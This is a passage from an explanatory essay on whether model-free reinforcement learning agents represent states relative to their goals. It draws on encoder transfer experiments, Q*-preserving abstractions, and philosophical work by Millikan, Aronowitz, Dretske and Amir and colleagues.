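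Learning values for five other goals at the same time was the additional task that helped ReLU encoders most. This fits the result that preserving values for more rewards can require distinguishing more states. With fuzzy tiling, the same task made transfer worse.

A frozen encoder can fail on a new goal even if it has kept the information needed. When Wang and colleagues used only a linear formula to compute the new values from the encoder's output, none of the encoders beat training from scratch, including those that transferred well to a small network with two hidden layers. Those encoders had kept the information in a form that a linear formula couldn't use. The ReLU encoders' poor transfer to distant goals could therefore mean that they had dropped part of the agent's position, or that they had stored it in a form that the small network was slow to decode.

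Transfer also worked in three Atari games for Rainbow, a more advanced model-free descendant of DQN. The encoder learned on a game's default mode, and a new value network then learned other modes, usually faster than an agent trained from scratch. The modes vary features such as the speed and number of vehicles on a road, so they test transfer to new dynamics and images more than to a new reward.

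Halvagal and colleagues later connected transfer in Atari games to their distinction between value learning and policy learning. In the games they selected, algorithms whose hidden layers reflected symmetries of the environment transferred better than those whose layers grouped states by action. Grouping states by best action is a poor starting point for a new reward, because A-red and E share a best action only while going left yields more reward in both. A symmetry of the transitions still holds when the reward changes, but it helps with the new task only if the new reward has the same symmetry.

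## Is a model-free agent's state representation inherently goal-relative?

A model-free agent learns only values or a policy, and both depend on its reward. It is tempting to conclude that such an agent represents its surroundings only in terms of what it is after. The argument for this conclusion has four premises:

- P1. A successful model-free agent encodes $Q^*$ or something close to it.
- P2. The coarsest abstraction that preserves $Q^*$ ignores whatever makes no difference to reward.
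- P3. Training brings the agent's representation near that coarsest abstraction.
- P4. A representation is goal-relative if reward fixes its distinctions.

If the argument is correct, an agent trained on the ten-state example would not represent the lamp at all, and it would treat A-red and B as the same situation because they have the same value.

### What a successful agent has to encode

An agent can succeed even if its value estimates are badly wrong. If it estimates left at 10 and right at 9 in A-red, it still goes left. So P1 is not true of successful agents in general. It is more plausible for particular algorithms, especially Q-learning, whose estimates converge to $Q^*$ if the agent keeps exploring.

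Even a value learner may learn something other than $Q^*$. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, points out that an action's expected return also depends on the agent's later choices. SARSA, a relative of Q-learning, updates its estimates using the action the agent takes next. If a SARSA agent sometimes acts at random, it has to distinguish B from B′ because it might make a mistake in C′, even though their $Q^*$ values are equal. The difference between their learned values disappears only if the agent gradually stops exploring.

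A pure policy learner needs less information than $Q^*$ contains. In the ten-state example, it only needs to distinguish F, where right is best, from the other nine states, where left is best or tied.

We can repair P1 to handle these cases by replacing $Q^*$ with whatever the algorithm has to output. The coarsest abstraction that preserves this output will still depend on the reward, so we can keep the argument. The repaired argument gives a different result for an agent that is competent at many goals, because its policy must contain the transition probabilities of its environment.

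### What the coarsest abstraction ignores

P2 follows from the definitions, because states that differ only in a distractor have equal $Q^*$. But the coarsest abstraction ignores some things that affect reward, such as the delay in B and the possible mistake in C′. It can also keep details that don't affect which action is best, since a shaped reward can prevent any states from being merged without changing any optimal action. The partition depends on the exact numbers in the reward function, which are not quite the same as a goal in the everyday sense of what an agent is trying to bring about.

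The partition depends on the discount factor and the transitions as well as on reward. A-red and B share a class because a reward of 2 one step later is worth 1 now when the discount factor is 0.5. At 0.9, going left from B is worth 1.8, and the class of four splits into {A-red, A-green} and {B, B′}. The discount factor is arguably part of the agent's objective, but the transitions are not, and they also affect the partition. If going left from B led to E instead of C, it would be worth 1.5, and B would need its own class. So reward determines the distinctions, as P4 requires, only if we hold the environment constant.

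### Whether training gets there

P3 is the weakest premise. Every merging condition allows states to be merged but does not require it, and a network can compute $Q^*$ perfectly while its hidden layers still encode the colour of the lamp.

Konidaris offers some support for P3, arguing that the layered structure of a deep network strongly encourages a representation suited to the policy. But that representation can still be much finer than the coarsest abstraction, and the encoders researchers have measured usually retained some irrelevant detail.

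A defender of P3 could say that the agent's representation is the network's output, where states with equal $Q^*$ do become identical. That would make P3 true but the conclusion trivial, because a list of action values obviously depends on the reward.

A better defence is that distinctions are costly. Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, uses a measure from earlier work on human planning, in which the value of a representation $c$ is

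$$\text{VOR}(c) = U(\pi_c) - C(c)$$

Here $U(\pi_c)$ is the expected utility of acting on the best plan made with $c$, and $C(c)$ is the penalty for the computation needed to use $c$. Suppose each abstract state adds 0.01 to $C(c)$. The full set of ten states and the seven classes of the coarsest $Q^*$-irrelevant abstraction support equally good policies, so the seven classes score 0.03 higher. But if the agent can find the best policy that the policy learner's two groups allow, those two groups score another 0.05 higher. Pressure to reduce computation can therefore favour a partition coarser than the $Q^*$ one, unless something also forces the agent to keep the values accurate.

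Earlier training can also keep an agent from reaching the coarsest partition. Suppose a network first learns the lamp task, in which the best action depends on the lamp's colour, and is then trained on the original reward. Its encoder has already learned to separate A-red from A-green, and nothing in the new training error removes that distinction.

Aronowitz describes a human counterpart, Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. She no longer believes the rules about food matter, but when she plans lunch she still asks whether to have meat or dairy. Her way of dividing up the options comes from values she has given up.

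The divisions people make also come from sources that were never values. Aronowitz cites an experiment in which people watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. French speakers were more likely than German speakers to press it when a movement changed direction. French tends to use a new verb at that point, while German keeps the same one.

Aronowitz concludes that the way humans divide up possibilities is itself part of valuing, not a "mere reflection" of rewards represented elsewhere. On this view, Masha is ambivalent because her explicit values conflict with her categories, and she could resolve the conflict by changing either. Aronowitz accepts the "mere reflection" view for some artificial agents, such as a maze-solving robot whose designer works out which states would best serve its reward. A trained network falls in between, because the reward shapes its encoder,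 but so do its architecture, activation function and any tasks it learned earlier.

### Three meanings of "goal-relative"

Even if P1 to P3 were true, the conclusion would depend on what "goal-relative" means, and the term has at least three meanings. A representation is *reward-selected* if the reward determines which distinctions the agent keeps, *goal-revealing* if someone inspecting it could work out the goal, and *goal-bound* if it is useless for any other goal. The four premises support only the claim that the representation is reward-selected.

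A partition selected by reward need not reveal the agent's goal. Doubling every reward doubles every optimal value and leaves the partition unchanged, though the agent arguably still has the same goal. Changing the reward for going left in E from 3 to −3 does change the goal. The optimal values become (−3, 0) in E and (0.5, 0) in F, so the agent now goes right in E, and in F it goes left to stay away from E. The seven classes are the same as before, so someone who saw only the partition could not tell whether the agent was heading for E or avoiding it.

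The partition rules out some goals. If it merges the two lamp colours and preserves the agent's $Q^*$, the agent's reward can't make A-red and A-green worth different amounts. Aronowitz illustrates this with three robots in hedge mazes. One trims the hedges and needs to represent their height and length, one finds its way through and needs a floor plan, and one clears the paths and needs the position and weight of each obstacle. Given only the three state spaces, we could guess which robot has which job. But we couldn't tell from a record of hedge heights whether a robot keeps hedges short or lets them grow, because the record is equally useful for both. Aronowitz notes more generally that the same state space can be the best one for many combinations of rewards and expectations.

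A partition selected using rewards also need not be tied to one goal. The same seven classes work for an agent that seeks E and for one that avoids it. A-red, A-green, B and B′ never lead to D, E or F, so a designer could change all six rewards in D, E and F to any numbers and the partition would still preserve $Q^*$. The partition is inadequate for the lamp task, however. How useful a representation is for other goals varies by degree and depends on those goals.

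When researchers froze a trained encoder and trained a new value network on top, some encoders worked well even for distant goals. Butlin notes that DQN learns each Atari game separately and loses the ability to play one when it trains on another. This loss isn't evidence that trained networks are goal-bound. It happens because the new training overwrites the old weights, so it doesn't show that the old encoder would have been useless for the new game.

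The action values attached to the partition reveal far more than the partition itself. In E, values of (3, 0) and (−3, 0) distinguish the agent that wants the outcome of the left action from the agent that doesn't. Someone who also knows the transition probabilities and the discount factor can calculate each action's expected reward.

The values don't include the outcome that the agent is acting for. The table's entry for going right in F is 1.5, with no record of E or the reward of 3. Psychologists distinguish habits from goal-directed decisions on similar grounds, and Shea, Krug and Tobler, in *Conceptual representations in goal-directed decision making*, review evidence that the distinction holds in humans as well as other animals. A common test is to make an outcome worthless and see whether the subject changes its behaviour before trying the action again.

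A Q-learning agent fails this test, so by the psychologists' standard its behavior is habitual, even though we are calling its states goal-relative. Suppose E stops giving reward, and the agent can learn this only by going there. With a learning rate of 1, it goes right from F two more times. It learns that E gives nothing on the first trip, but its estimate for F doesn't drop until the second. An agent that represented the outcome and its location could change its choice in F as soon as it learned that E gives nothing.

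### Values that describe and direct at once

If action values both record something about the environment and move the agent to act, they may not fit the usual division between beliefs and desires. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, describes representations of this type, starting from Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a grocery list, which can be a shopping list or an inventory. When the list doesn't match the contents of the bag, the mistake is in the bag if it's a shopping list and in the list if it's an inventory. Millikan calls the shopping list directive and the inventory descriptive.

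Some representations both describe the world and direct action. Millikan names them after the pushmi-pullyu, the animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories that faces both ways. When a hen finds food and calls, her chicks come to that place and eat. The call is directive because its function is to bring them there, and descriptive because it works properly only if there is food. It leads straight to the action, without the chicks first forming a belief about food, recalling a desire to eat and inferring that they should go. Millikan argues that such representations are more primitive than beliefs and desires, which an animal can use only if it can combine them by inference.

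Action values fit this description well. The value of going left from B is descriptive because it is correct only if the expected return is 1, and learning corrects it when it is wrong. It also helps to direct the agent, which picks the action with the highest value without consulting a separate representation of its goal. However, the choice depends on the whole set of values for a state, so a single value cannot direct it alone. For example, left in F and right in D both have the value 0.5, and an optimal agent takes neither.

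Shea (2014), in *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational*, applies Millikan's term to a different quantity, the reward prediction error. This is the gap between the reward an agent expected and the feedback it got, and neuroscientists have found that certain dopamine neurons signal it. In Shea's account, an action value represents the average reward for performing an action. The error represents that this value is too high or too low, and by how much, and it also instructs the system to revise the value.

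In Q-learning, the feedback includes another estimate, the value of the next state. When the agent first goes left from B, its estimate for C is still 0, so the prediction error is 0 even though its estimate for going left is 1 too low. Shea's detailed model avoids this problem because its rewards arrive immediately. A 2014 blog post about Shea's paper adds that what the errors represent is clearer than how the reward expectations are structured.

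Philosophers have a parallel dispute about whether pleasure and displeasure represent how good or bad something is or are commands, such as "more of this!" (Carruthers 2023 compares the two views). For artificial agents, the answer depends partly on the algorithm. The probabilities in a learned policy resemble commands, because a 90% probability of going left doesn't have to match any fact about the environment. PPO separates description from command, since its value function predicts return but doesn't choose actions. Q-learning uses the same Q-values to predict return and choose actions.

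*The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* ties desire even more closely to expectation, holding that to desire something is to expect, in a certain way, that it will be rewarding. An action value is an expectation of reward, but it attaches to an action in a state, not to a thing desired. The habit-bound agent in F has something like an urge to go right, without desiring what it will get in E.

Unlike the values, the partition does not direct behavior on its own, since agents that behave in opposite ways in F use the same seven classes. An encoder's vector is harder to classify. Millikan discusses a bee that marks the location of nectar on an inner map, and counts the mark as both descriptive and directive if the bee only ever uses it to fly there. By the same reasoning, a vector used only by the layers that choose actions would also be both.

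*Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* (Pain and Mann, 2024) sets out the theory behind this reasoning. A representation is an intermediary between a sender and a receiver whose functions come from a process of selection, and reinforcement learning can be such a process. In a network, the encoder is the sender and the later layers are the receiver. If someone freezes the encoder and trains a new value layer on the version of the task where E gives −3, the vector for F stays the same but now leads the agent left. The vector still carries the same information about the state, but the action it directs depends on the layers that receive it.

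### Starting from the goal instead of the state

Konidaris argues for goal-relative states on grounds that don't depend on how networks train. A general-purpose robot has one body and one set of sensors, so Konidaris models everything it does as a single MDP, with raw sensor readings as states and motor commands as actions. The reward and perhaps the discount factor change from task to task, but the transitions don't, so if chess and juggling call for different abstract states, the difference comes from the objective. The raw MDP is too large to solve directly, and Konidaris concludes that the robot must be able to build a new abstraction for each problem.

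This argument is about what a general agent needs, and it supports only the claim that good abstractions are selected by reward. Such an abstraction can reveal a lot about the surroundings. In one of Konidaris's examples, a robot in a square room sees only the image from its front camera and receives a reward of 10 in one corner and −1 for hitting a wall. A learning algorithm with some built-in assumptions about physics turned those images into a compact representation that matches the layout of the room. The layout would be just as useful if the reward moved to another corner.

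Amir, Niv and Langdon (2023), in *States as goal-directed concepts*, take the more radical position that state representations are "fully goal dependent". Most theories of abstraction start with a set of ground states and specify which ones an agent may merge. Amir and colleagues start with the goal, defined as a preference ordering over experiences (sequences of observations and actions) or over probability distributions of experiences. All the experiences that the agent finds equally desirable form one "telic" state, from the Greek word for purpose.

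In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) give the example of a walk to the park. If you care only about getting there, every route belongs to the same telic state. If you also want coffee, routes that pass your favourite café belong to a different telic state from those that don't. They trace the idea to Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of around the seventh century, who held that we group things under a concept because they serve the same purpose. On this account, various objects count as cups because a thirsty person can drink from them.

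Telic states are by definition selected by reward, if "reward" includes any preference, but they do not reveal the agent's goal. Reversing a preference leaves equally desirable experiences equally desirable. For example, a person who wants to pass the café and a person who wants to avoid it divide the routes in the same way.

Amir and colleagues had to infer an actual goal from behaviour. They used data from rats that smelled an odour and then poked their noses into one of two wells for sugar water. One well gave more sugar water or a shorter wait than the other. They then fitted weights on amount, delay and side to each rat's choices, fixing the overall size of the weights in advance. Compared with simulated rats that chose at random, the real rats had significantly larger weights on getting more and waiting less, but not on choosing the right-hand well.

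Telic states also group something different from what P4 is about. They classify what has happened, or what a policy would make happen, rather than the agent's current situation. In the rat study, two histories of the same length share a telic state if they have the same running score. If an agent's goal is to collect reward, this rule puts going left from F to A-red and going right from F to E in the same telic state, because the score is 0 after either move. But the agent can now collect 1 in A-red and 3 in E, so $Q^*$-irrelevance keeps those two states apart.

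Part of the agent's picture of the world also doesn't depend on its goal in this theory. The theory takes the possible observations and actions as given. Amir and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves the senses to be explained instead of states, though they suggest that goals may shape perception as well. The 2025 paper also assumes that the agent has a fixed model of its environment, which it uses to estimate how likely each experience is under a given policy. Such an agent is not model-free, and its model stays the same when its goal changes.

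Even within this framework, the coarsest representation that fits the goal isn't always the best. *Learning telic-controllable state representations* (2024) considers agents that can make only simple changes to their policy. Such an agent may be unable to reach some telic states from where it starts. Refining the goal splits telic states into smaller ones and can make all of them reachable, but the agent then makes distinctions that its original goal didn't require.

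### Selected by reward, but about the world

The opposing view is that reward can explain why an agent has a representation without being part of what it represents. Butlin recounts an example from the philosopher Fred Dretske. A bird's visual system enters a particular state whenever a red pellet is in view. The bird tries eating the pellets, finds them tasty, and learns to peck whenever its visual system is in that state. Dretske holds that the state now represents the presence of red pellets, because its correlation with them is part of why the bird learned to act on it. The reward explains why the state came to control pecking, but the state would still indicate red pellets if they turned bitter.

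Image classifiers support the same conclusion. After training on labelled pictures, the network AlexNet could have an internal pattern that occurs when it receives a picture of a panda. The labels determined which distinctions AlexNet learned, much as rewards do for an agent, but Butlin argues that AlexNet pursues no goal. A training signal can therefore determine which distinctions a network learns without making them relative to any goal of the network's own.

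In *Action control, forward models and expected rewards*, Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues (2021) come closer to the goal-relative side, arguing that representations in reinforcement learning exist to find successful actions, not to describe the world, and that the test of success is reward instead of accuracy. But the two tests often give the same result. They note that a robot hand that has to pick up a leaf must take account of the leaf's location, size and distance. An agent whose encoder got these wrong would earn less reward. They also observe that two agents can have the same representation of states but different rewards, which would be impossible if every representation were goal-revealing.

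We can specify the leaf's position and the colour of a pellet without mentioning reward. But A-red and B, which have different rewards and lead to different places, are in the same class only because left is worth 1 and right is worth 0 in both. That is an objective fact about the environment, just as it is an objective fact which plants sheep can eat, but nobody could pick out the class without knowing the reward. If an agent's encoder really kept only the $Q^*$ classes, many of its categories would be goal-relative in this stronger sense.

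The $Q^*$ classes would also make a poor map. Pain and Mann discuss the view that a map represents a place by sharing its structure. The coarsest bisimulation is such a map. Reward affects which details it omits, but the connections it shows are correct. Connections between $Q^*$ classes can be wrong, since A-red and B share a class but going left ends the task from A-red and not from B.

A model-free agent would be limited to such categories only if P3 were true and training merged everything that $Q^*$ allows it to merge. Training need not do this, so the same hidden layer can hold both the values and a usable map of the environment. If we know that an agent is model-free, we know what it was trained to predict or choose, but we have to examine its encoder to find out what else it represents.
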